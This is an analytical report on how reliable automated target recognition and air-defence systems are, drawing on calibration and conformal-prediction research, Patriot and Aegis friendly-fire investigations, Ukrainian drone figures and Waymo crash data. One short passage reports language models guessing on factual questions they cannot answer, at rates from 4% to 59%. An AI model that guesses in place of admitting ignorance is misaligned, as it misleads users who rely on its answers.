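A network's own confidence score is a more direct measure of doubt, if it is well calibrated. Suppose a network labels 1,000 objects in clear weather and 1,000 in fog, and gives the same scores both times:

| Stated confidence | Labels | Right in clear weather | Right in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 94% | 75% |
| 80% | 300 | 82% | 60% |
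| 60% | 100 | 57% | 50% |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and success, weighted by the number of labels. Here it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 percentage points in clear weather and 19 in fog. A weapon that fires only at a confidence of 95% would misidentify 6% of its targets in clear weather and 25% in fog, and the crew could not tell from the scores that the error rate had risen.

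Real networks show gaps of similar size. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports errors of 1.5 points on images of digits from familiar collections and 16.2 points on images from an unfamiliar one. In *RoboJev* (2026), a model that judges whether robots have completed their tasks had an error of 3.2 points on a familiar robot and 14.8 points in new settings. It often underestimated its chance of being right in the new settings, so engineers can't correct for unfamiliar conditions by subtracting a fixed amount from every confidence score.

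A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw numbers by a constant before the softmax. In the earlier example, the numbers 4, 2 and 1 gave "missile" a score of 84%. Dividing them by 2 lowers that to 63% without changing which label comes first. A constant chosen in clear weather may be wrong in fog. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that to choose the constant, engineers need labelled images from the conditions in which they will use the network.

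### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Low confidence is also an unreliable sign that an object is of an unknown type. Suppose a network reduces each image to one number, x, which is near 2 for missiles and near −2 for aircraft. It calculates the probability of "missile" as 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is 88% for a typical missile. If a weather balloon produces an x of 10, the formula gives more than 99.99%, because 10 is even further than 2 from the aircraft values.

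The balloon is 8 units from the nearest known type, so measuring distance would reveal the problem. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026) compares such measures for ships in radar images, including the distance to the nearest known type of ship and the distance to the centre of all the training images. According to the paper, distances to known types are more reliable than scores based on the network's labels, because the network never learned what to do with an unknown ship.

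A network can correctly label images that are unfamiliar to it. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), researchers trained several copies of a network on radar images and measured how far new images lay from a reference set. Four copies each flagged between 48% and 92% of the same 1,345 images as unfamiliar, although on average the networks labelled these images very well. A weapon that held fire whenever an image was flagged would reject many correct labels, and the number would depend on which copy it carried.

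Other tools check whether recent images as a group differ from the training images. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares the speed and accuracy of three of them. Speed matters because a drone that enters a fog bank may have to decide before it has collected enough foggy images for a reliable alarm.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that contains the true one at least, say, 90% of the time. It works with any trained network:

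1. Engineers take 99 labelled images that played no part in training. For each image, they subtract the network's score for the true label from 1, so a good answer gives a number near 0 and a bad one a number near 1.
2. They sort the 99 numbers and pick the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.92.
3. For a new image, they keep every label with a score of at least 1 − 0.92, or 8%.

If the scores are 84% for "missile", 11% for "aircraft" and 4% for "bird", the set is "missile or aircraft". A weapon that is allowed to fire only when the set contains "missile" alone would not fire.

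The guarantee holds because a new image from the same mix of conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. With n calibration images and an allowed error of α, engineers pick the number in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and then

probability that the set contains the true label ≥ 1 − α.

The network need not be accurate, but an inaccurate one produces large prediction sets. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies the method to aerial photographs and finds that fairly few labelled images can be enough for useful estimates.

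The 90% is an average over all images, so the rate can be lower for the images on which a weapon would act. Suppose 400 of 1,000 sets contain a single label and the other 600 always include the true one. All 100 permitted errors could then fall among the 400, and a weapon that acts only on single labels would be wrong 25% of the time. The rate can also be much lower in some conditions. If 90% of images are clear and 10% are foggy, the average is still 90% when the sets include the true label for 95% of the clear images but only 45% of the foggy ones. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) shows this pattern in a test in which a tenth of the images came from altered conditions. The standard method reached 90% overall but fell below that on the images that were hardest for the network.

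Under distribution shift, even the average is no longer guaranteed. True labels may receive lower scores in new conditions, so the 8% cut-off excludes too many of them. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows with medical images that a change in the mix of objects alone can lower the average. For example, sets might contain the true label for 98% of trucks and 82% of tanks, which averages 90% if the two are equally common. If nine in ten vehicles are tanks, the average falls to about 84%.

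### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is to recalibrate with labelled images from the new conditions, but in a war people may not have time to collect and check them. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, use unlabelled images and take the network's predictions as labels. To allow for the network's mistakes, they make some of those labels random when its predictions are uncertain. Their method loses less of the coverage guarantee than standard conformal prediction, but it produces larger prediction sets.

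Another approach is to prepare for a range of possible shifts. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tests three such methods on different mixtures of 26 kinds of data. All three met the target success rate in every mixture, while the standard method sometimes fell short. A separate method designed for the worst case also met the target, but it was far more cautious than necessary.

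Larger sets can quickly become useless to a weapon. For wildlife photographs from unfamiliar cameras, a repair in *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) produced sets that contained the correct label 90% of the time, with about 7 of the 182 possible labels in each set. Sets of that size would help a biologist, but a weapon given the set "tank, truck or tractor" could only hold fire or refer the decision to a person. Every repair also relies on new images or on an assumption about how far conditions can change, and an unexpected change can break it.

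### How often leading models guess

Language models can decline to answer, but some do so far more often than others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often each one guesses when it cannot answer correctly. In its October and November 2026 tests, this rate ranged from 4% to 59% among leading models.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If one guesses on 59% of the remaining 40 and the other on 4%, the first gives about 24 wrong answers and the second gives one or two. The 4% rate shows that developers can make a model admit ignorance much more often. But these were questions of fact, and a model that declines to guess a date may still misread a foggy image, so a command system that uses such a model needs its own test with unclear images and incomplete reports.

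### Why average accuracy misleads in war

Unlike weather, an opponent can deliberately choose the conditions in which a network performs worst. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, warn that a target-recognition system may excel in clear weather and fail in fog or against camouflage designed to confuse it. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) also includes jamming and deliberately misleading inputs among the conditions that radar recognition must withstand.

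Suppose a weapon's recognition system is right 99% of the time in nine-tenths of conditions and 59% of the time in the rest, so its average accuracy is 95%. If an opponent can create the conditions where it does worse whenever the weapon is in use, the system will be wrong 41% of the time.

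## Accident investigations: air-defence systems that failed in use

Researchers who test perception usually change one condition at a time, but in war several things can go wrong together, and accident investigations are the best record of how they combine. A Patriot missile battery failed to track an Iraqi missile in 1991, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and an American cruiser shot down an American jet in 2024. Investigators can often establish how such an accident happened, but they learn much less about how often to expect one, because they study only the cases in which a system failed.

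### Dhahran, 1991: an error that grew by the hour

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a U.S. Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A battery of the Army's Patriot air-defence missiles was guarding the nearby air base but did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by congressional auditors, traces the failure to how the battery's computer calculated time.

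When Patriot's radar picks up an object that looks like a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. The system then ignores everything outside a small window, called the range gate, around that position. If the object appears inside the window, the system confirms that it is a Scud and keeps tracking it. If the window is in the wrong place, the system loses the Scud.

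The computer's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment it started, as a whole number. To predict a position, the computer converted this count to seconds by multiplying it by 0.1, with only 24 binary digits of precision. Because 0.1 has no exact binary form, the stored value was too small by about one part in a million, or 2⁻²⁰. The resulting error therefore grew with running time:

error = 2⁻²⁰ × time since the computer started.

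After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the error was 0.3433 seconds. GAO calculated how far it would move the window:

| Hours of running | Error in time (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot cannot track a Scud once the window has shifted by 50%, which takes about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The distances in the table are for a missile flying at 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere, GAO gives a Scud's speed as about 1,680 metres per second, and at that speed the shift after 100 hours would be nearer 575 metres.

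### Why the clock error did not cancel out

Skeel pointed out that a slow clock alone can't explain the failure. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time since the computer started. If both times are too small by the same proportion, one part in a million, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all the error. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error is about a millionth of a second, and a Scud travels less than two millimetres in that time.

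The problem came mainly from an incomplete software update. Programmers had written the original software about 20 years earlier for a system meant to shoot down aircraft. To handle faster ballistic missiles, they later added a routine that converted the clock time more accurately. The program needed this routine in about half a dozen places, but they did not add it to all of them, so the computer sometimes subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one.

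Suppose one pulse comes exactly 100 hours after the start and the next comes a second later. The old routine gives the time of the first pulse as 359,999.6567 seconds, and the new routine gives the time of the next as 360,001.0000. The difference is 1.3433 seconds when it should be 1. Either routine would have been accurate enough if the programmers had used it throughout. The error is an example of what Littlewood and Strigini warned about, that a repair can introduce a new fault.

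### A warning without a number

The Army had learned of the problem two weeks before the attack. American commanders had decided not to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February they reported that the window had shifted by 20% after eight hours. That is 2.5% an hour, from which the Army could easily have calculated the 20-hour limit. According to GAO, Army officials did not do so. They assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours at a time, since engineers had designed Patriot to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place.

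The officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the window, but did not say how long was too long. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud struck.

This fault was deterministic, but it would have looked random to the crews. Two batteries with the same software could face identical Scuds, and only the one restarted that morning would track its Scud, because their internal state, the number on the clock, differed. If a crew restarted the computer every 100 hours and Scuds arrived at random times, the system would fail to track 80% of them, because it would be past the 20-hour limit for 80 of every 100 hours. If the crew restarted it every eight hours, this fault would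 never cause a failure.

A correct clock might still not have saved the soldiers. Skeel noted serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### The Tornado, 2003

Twelve years later, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot's main task was again to stop ballistic missiles. Its crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a crew in Kuwait fired at what they took for an anti-radiation missile. They hit a British Tornado bomber returning to base and killed both airmen.

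The system displays its computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent a coded IFF ("identification friend or foe") radio query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire.

The official British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found eight contributory factors. The computer classified objects by their flight path and other features, including whether they replied to an IFF query. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent towards the airfield. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and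 based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply. It had passed a test before take-off, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. Some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen did not know to follow the procedure for a silent transponder. The Patriot battery could also have used a second, unencrypted type of query, but it had not loaded the codes. If the whole transponder had lost power, it could not have answered that query either.

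The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they knew less than usual about which aircraft were around them. The ministry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, but people still authorised the shot. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have relabelled the Tornado as its flight path changed.

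Scharre describes the accident as the failure of three separate safeguards: the computer's label, the IFF query and the human decision. The inquiry's findings show that these were closely linked. The lack of an IFF reply was one of the criteria for the label, and the crew had learned to trust the label. For an aircraft on a suspicious flight path, one dead transponder could therefore make all three fail. If each safeguard failed once in 100 uses, the joint failure rate for such an aircraft would then be close to one in 100, compared with one in a million if the safeguards were independent.

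American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports U.S. Central Command's shorter explanation, which was that Patriot misidentified the aircraft because the transponder failed, and that the crew was not negligent. The two accounts are compatible, but an engineer who read only the American one would repair the transponder without changing the broad criteria.

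### The F/A-18, 2003

On 2 April, two U.S. Navy F/A-18 jets were flying back to their aircraft carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's version of what followed:

1. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre that coordinated several batteries.
2. The centre also marked the jet's track as a missile.
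3. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected a missile too, and concluded that it was the target.
4. Each report made the crews more confident in the others, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

The second battery's report may not have been the independent confirmation it seemed to be. According to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), Patriot radars that were close together and following the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" of ballistic missiles that did not exist. If that happened here, both reports had the same cause.

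John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the accidents, describes the order to fire differently in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon under the American definition. Hawley writes that commanders had responded to the loss of the Tornado by putting the launchers on standby, so that people could take a second look before any shot. When the false missile appeared, the officer in charge at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Hawley thinks the interceptor's own seeker then searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18.

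Central Command's summary and Hawley's account therefore disagree about whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley had read the inquiry documents but was writing 14 years later, and the full reports are classified. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the U.S. Department of Defense, wrote that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes. If Hawley is right, an order that was safe in one internal state started an attack in another, and the officer either did not know the state or forgot it. The accident would resemble Dhahran in that respect.

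### Problems the Army already knew about

Both weaknesses were known before 2003. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the Army's research laboratory, reported that Patriot had misclassified aircraft in a series of operational tests. Engineers had not fully corrected the problem, and operators' training had not covered it. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted IFF system had also performed poorly in many exercises, and said it was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

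The operators had also lost some of the skill they needed to catch such mistakes. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the cause was 12 years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles. Hawley argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if an operator approves every shot in principle.

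Hawley blamed the accidents more on much earlier decisions than on the crews, who had done what the Army taught them. Designers had automated as many functions as they could and left the rest to people, without checking that people could do it. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no friendly aircraft to confuse with a target.

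### Two errors out of how many?

American Patriots made 11 engagements in the 2003 war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. Measured against the number of chances to make a mistake, the same two accidents look very different:

| What the two accidents are counted against | Number | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot engagements by U.S. units | 11 | 18% |
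| Flights by coalition aircraft | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Times a Patriot unit could have observed a friendly aircraft | Millions | At most about 1 in a million |

The Defense Science Board supplied the last two counts and pointed out that with about 60 Patriot units and so many flights, even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen. Ding gives a higher share of mistakes, 25%, by adding a case in which Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16 and the F-16's pilot fired at the battery. Patriot did not fire in that case, so 18% is the better figure for mistaken shots.

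A commander deciding whether to trust a Patriot's next shot needs the 18% figure, while a pilot planning a flight needs the figure of one in 20,500. The two differ so much because enemy missiles were rare, like lawful targets in the earlier drone example. With nine missiles among 41,000 friendly flights, the system would have had to fire on fewer than about one friendly flight in 87,000 for 95% of its engagements to be correct.

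All these rates are very uncertain. Two accidents in 41,000 flights are compatible with a rate between one in 5,700 and one in 170,000. Even if the 11 engagements were independent, two mistakes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true share from 2% to 52%. They were not independent, since they shared software, training and rules, and commanders changed the rules after the first accident. After the second accident, the Air Force barred Patriot from firing without its permission. According to Hawley, there were no more launches in that war, so nobody learned whether the change would have worked.

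### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2025, the Navy published a 152-page investigation of a more recent case. Just before midnight, Greenwich time, on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in the Red Sea, defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman against drones and missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi forces. The cruiser fired one missile at each of two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier. The two people in the first jet ejected just before the missile hit and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

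The ship's crew had taken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. Equipment and people both contributed, as The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes in detail. The Washington Times (2025) adds that a new team had just taken over in the ship's combat centre. The findings fall into two groups:

| | Equipment and software | People and procedures |
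|---|---|---|
| IFF | Failed intermittently; other ships had the same software problem | The new team did not know about the failure |
| Link 16, a radio network that shares aircraft positions | Failed often, including for about three hours that evening | The crew believed it was working |
| Radar | A radar aircraft overhead had problems with its set | The ship reduced its own radar coverage while a helicopter landed |
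| Preparation | | The ship had spent 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, and took no part in planning that day's air strikes |
| Stopping the attack | | People ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire |

The crew's false belief that IFF was working mattered because silence is evidence of an enemy only if a friend would have answered. Suppose missiles and friendly jets are equally common, and missiles never answer. If the ship's equipment works and 1% of friendly jets still fail to answer, a silent object has a 99% chance of being a missile. If the equipment is broken, nothing answers, and the chance stays at 50%. The crew were treating an uninformative test as strong evidence. A working IFF system would have identified the jets, but a warning that it was broken might also have been enough to make the crew check other information.

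In public, the Navy blamed people more than software. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions poor joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group, but not software. According to Task & Purpose, the investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that people at several levels could have prevented it. Yet more training on Gettysburg would not have repaired the software fault behind the IFF problem, which a Navy officer told reporters was "across the board" and not limited to cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that links the radar, computers and missiles on its warships.

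People chose to fire in this case, so it is not direct evidence of how an automatic system would have behaved. But a program set to fire at any fast, silent object heading for the carrier would have received the same faulty information. The timeline is also a reason to doubt that a supervisor could stop a weapon in time. The ship launched both missiles within about a minute. After the first report of the engagement, the officer on watch for the carrier's group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, although someone had called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

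### Normal accidents or late feedback?

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general explanation for accidents of this kind after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. There, a leaking seal shut down two pumps, someone had left a valve closed in the backup system, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown it was closed. Perrow argued that such accidents are "normal" in systems whose parts interact in too many ways for anyone to foresee them all, and are so tightly coupled that one failure leads to the next before people can intervene. Designers can make these accidents rarer, but some will still happen given enough use.

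Scharre applied this theory to the Patriot shootdowns and concluded that autonomous weapons will have normal accidents too. He recommended keeping a person in control of each engagement where possible.

Ding thinks this view overlooks earlier causes. He argues that many accidents begin years before, when a military orders the software. American forces have usually bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which a contractor completes the requirements, design, programming and testing in turn. Users try the system only near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. Ding describes three ways this leads to accidents.

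Screens and controls may not suit people under stress. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing and the ship's Aegis system had its altitude right, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show whether an aircraft was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive numbers during a fight. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued for an indicator for this in the 1970s, but his employer had not listened.

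Developers may also misjudge how people will use the system, as they did at Dhahran. Or users may find a fault that is already too costly to fix by the time they test the system. Ding gives this as the reason the Army took so long to fix Patriot's identification problems.

The two theories explain different accidents best. Ding accepts that the ghost missile in the F/A-18 case fits Perrow's theory, since few people would have predicted that nearby radars would create one. He denies that Dhahran was a normal accident, because specialists understood the cause and had already written the fix. The Tornado case also fits Ding's account better, because many exercises had revealed the IFF problem. The Gettysburg case partly fits both theories. The crew had seen the IFF system fail for weeks, but nobody could have foreseen the combination of a change of watch, a landing helicopter, a faulty radar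 aircraft and an early Houthi attack.

Better training is an alternative to redesign, and a third group of scholars holds that disciplined organisations can run dangerous systems safely for years. Ding replies that even an expert Patriot crew would have had little time or information to overrule the computer. That is fair for the Tornado, but less so for Dhahran, where he claims that a better Army organisation could not have prevented the failure. A message telling crews to restart their computers every eight hours would at least have prevented the clock problem.

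Dhahran is also a problem for Ding's proposal to release software in small steps and revise it as users report problems. The Army was already doing something like this. It changed Patriot's software six times during the conflict and corrected the clock within five days of receiving the Israeli data. But Skeel's account shows that one of these hurried changes had created the mismatch between the two conversions. Software revised this quickly must be tested just as quickly, including with long runs like those the Army carried out only after the war.

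Ding's example of success is the software that the U.S. Air Force used to schedule flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with users, and when the number of flights overloaded the program, they fixed it within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission, with less at stake if the software went wrong, and that continuous revision may not suit systems such as nuclear command.

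Another weakness of his evidence is that it relies on accidents. Waterfall development was the usual method, so many military systems that have never had a serious accident were also built that way. Official investigators seldom help, because they concentrate on the crew. The 153-page report on the Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, which developed Aegis. Testing whether early feedback from users makes accidents less frequent would require comparing the accident rates of systems developed with and without it and used for similar work.

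## Field records: drones in war, military trials and self-driving cars

Unlike accident investigations, field records can show how often a system works if someone counts every use as well as every failure. Few organisations keep such a count. Ukraine's published count of drone strikes leaves out the drones that missed. Among the American companies that run driverless cars, only Waymo publishes its mileage.

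### What the guidance on Ukrainian drones does

The most common Ukrainian-built attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from its camera. Its main weakness is the radio link. Russian jammers drown the signal in noise, and hills or buildings can block it as the drone descends towards its target.

Automatic terminal guidance takes over for the last part of a drone's flight. According to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, the software stores an image of the target and keeps the drone locked on to it even if it moves. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* describes one such system, TFL-1, which guides the drone over the final 400 to 500 metres after the pilot loses contact. If a person picked the target beforehand, the drone is only semi-autonomous under the American definition.

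Newer drones automate more of their navigation and targeting. According to Ukraine's defence ministry, as reported by Euromaidan Press (2026), some long-range drones find their position without satellite navigation by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images. Near the target, their software identifies military equipment in the video. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, describes similar software on the Hornet, a fixed-wing drone that recognises military targets and can complete an attack if it loses contact with its operator.

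A Hornet would be an autonomous weapon if it lost contact and then picked its own target, but most accounts don't describe it doing so. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026) calls this class of drone semi-autonomous, and The Decoder reports that no AI application in use covers every step from identifying a target to striking it. Ukraine's combat record is therefore mainly evidence about weapons whose targets were chosen by a person.

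### Hit rates and their sources

The most widely quoted figures come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which the American think tank CSIS published in March 2025. It puts the success rate at 10–20% for drones under manual control and 70–80% for those with autonomous navigation. Crews who used to need eight or nine drones per target now often need only one or two. The Decoder still quoted the same success rates in 2026.

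These figures are estimates from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, not counts from flight logs, and the manufacturers have a commercial interest in high success rates. The figures are also imprecise. CSIS describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, but going from 10–20% to 70–80% is a 3.5- to eightfold increase. A drone can count as successful if it lands within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a particular point of the target.

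Few drones had this guidance at the time. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a year in which it built nearly 2 million drones. If the best crews got the AI-enhanced drones first, or used them on easier targets, part of the improvement came from the crews and targets rather than the guidance. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025. That would give the guidance to many more ordinary crews.

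The maker of another drone, the Bumblebee, claims a direct-hit rate of over 70% in a sales pamphlet, according to DroneXL (2026), so the claim only weakly supports the similar CSIS figure. Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025. A *New York Times* article reproduced in the AI Incident Database describes one attack in which a Bumblebee hit a building that piloted drones had missed, but it was unclear whether the explosion had harmed any soldiers inside.

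Ukraine also counted 819,737 video-confirmed strikes in 2025, according to another article by DroneXL (2026). This record is far larger than any laboratory could produce, but calculating a hit rate also requires the number of launches. Ukraine would have launched about 5.5 million drones if 15% hit, or about 1.1 million if 75% did.

### Jamming, weather, mechanical faults and recognition

Even an accurate hit rate depends on which drones it includes. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones with terminal guidance. Ten turn back or crash because of weather or mechanical faults, and jamming stops another 30 before they lock on to a target. Of the 60 that lock on, 48 hit. The unit can correctly report a success rate of 48% of launches or 80% of lock-ons. Only the 80% rate measures the terminal guidance, but a commander deciding how many drones to send needs the 48% rate.

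None of the published Ukrainian figures separates these causes, but jamming and pilot skill probably account for most of the improvement. CSIS attributes the improvement to the drones' reduced need for constant manual control and a stable link. Drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable also avoid jamming, and they need no recognition software. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that they now make up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The Guard has relied more on cables than on AI guidance to avoid jamming. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, argues that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem, which may be true for some units.

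There is much less evidence on target recognition. CSIS reports that AI has extended the range at which drones recognise targets from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. It also says the software can distinguish decoys from real targets and recognise camouflaged ones. But the same report lists camouflaged targets, fast-moving targets and sensor faults in bad weather among the problems that have slowed the use of AI, and it gives no failure rate for any of them.

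Old figures can also quickly become misleading. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. By spring 2026, according to Axe, drones with AI targeting were striking Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

The most serious limitation of hit rates for assessing autonomous weapons is that they do not measure unintended engagements. If a pilot or software mistakes a civilian van for a military one and the drone strikes it, the strike still counts as a hit. To calculate the share of targets that were correctly selected, investigators would have to find out what each drone hit, often behind enemy lines and from a few seconds of video.

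### Drone boats in American trials

The public record of recent American trials consists largely of leaks, although trials should be easier to document than combat. In August 2025, the Reuters journalist Jeans reported two accidents involving the U.S. Navy's drone boats. In one of them, a boat stalled during a July test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage in which the second boat approaches at high speed and hits a wave just before the collision.

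A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. The captain fell into the water and declined medical attention after being rescued.

One anonymous source told Jeans that a combination of software failures and human error caused both accidents. The errors included communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and the separate software that controlled them. Testing each program alone could easily have missed such a fault. Neither accident involved target recognition, so they are evidence about the other parts of the system.

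The Navy and the two boatbuilders, Saronic and BlackSea, declined to comment. The Pentagon paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the vessels, but did not publicly blame the company. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. A Pentagon spokesperson described the trials as part of a "competitive and iterative approach", in which companies and operators improve the boats between tests.

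That defence is reasonable, because a trial is the right place to discover that a boat stalls. But as with the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, nobody can calculate a failure rate from two accidents without knowing how often the boats sailed. The published causes also come from one unnamed source, so outsiders can't check whether later versions have fixed them.

### Crash rates of driverless cars

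Driverless cars have by far the best public record of any machine that uses learned components to move among people. Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In the United States, companies must report crashes of such cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo combines these reports with its own mileage, which reached 271.3 million driverless miles in June 2026, and compares the result with human drivers in the same areas:

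| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row is based on about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Because the count is so small, it is consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from 85% to 99%.

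The human rates also depend on Waymo's choices. Waymo raised the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, left out freeways, and weighted each district by how much its own cars drive there. The human drivers include drunk and tired ones, so the comparison is with actual traffic rather than with a careful driver. Quartz (2026) reports another limit raised by analysts, that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

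The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, independently estimated Waymo's crash rate in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), using crashes from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million miles, which was 68% below the human rate. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% below the human rate, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

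The agreement makes it unlikely that Waymo's result comes mainly from its counting method. But the IIHS estimate depends on judgements about severity, and it varies between cities, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively little. The researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company, because the others do not publish their driverless mileage.

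Crash counts also combine crashes with different causes. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025. The crash that was arguably most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel fell off.

### The miles needed to judge deaths

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare death rates. In the United States, a little over one person dies for every 100 million miles of driving. If the figure is 1.1, a fleet would need to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show, by the 3/n rule, that it has a lower death rate. With one death, it would need about 430 million miles.

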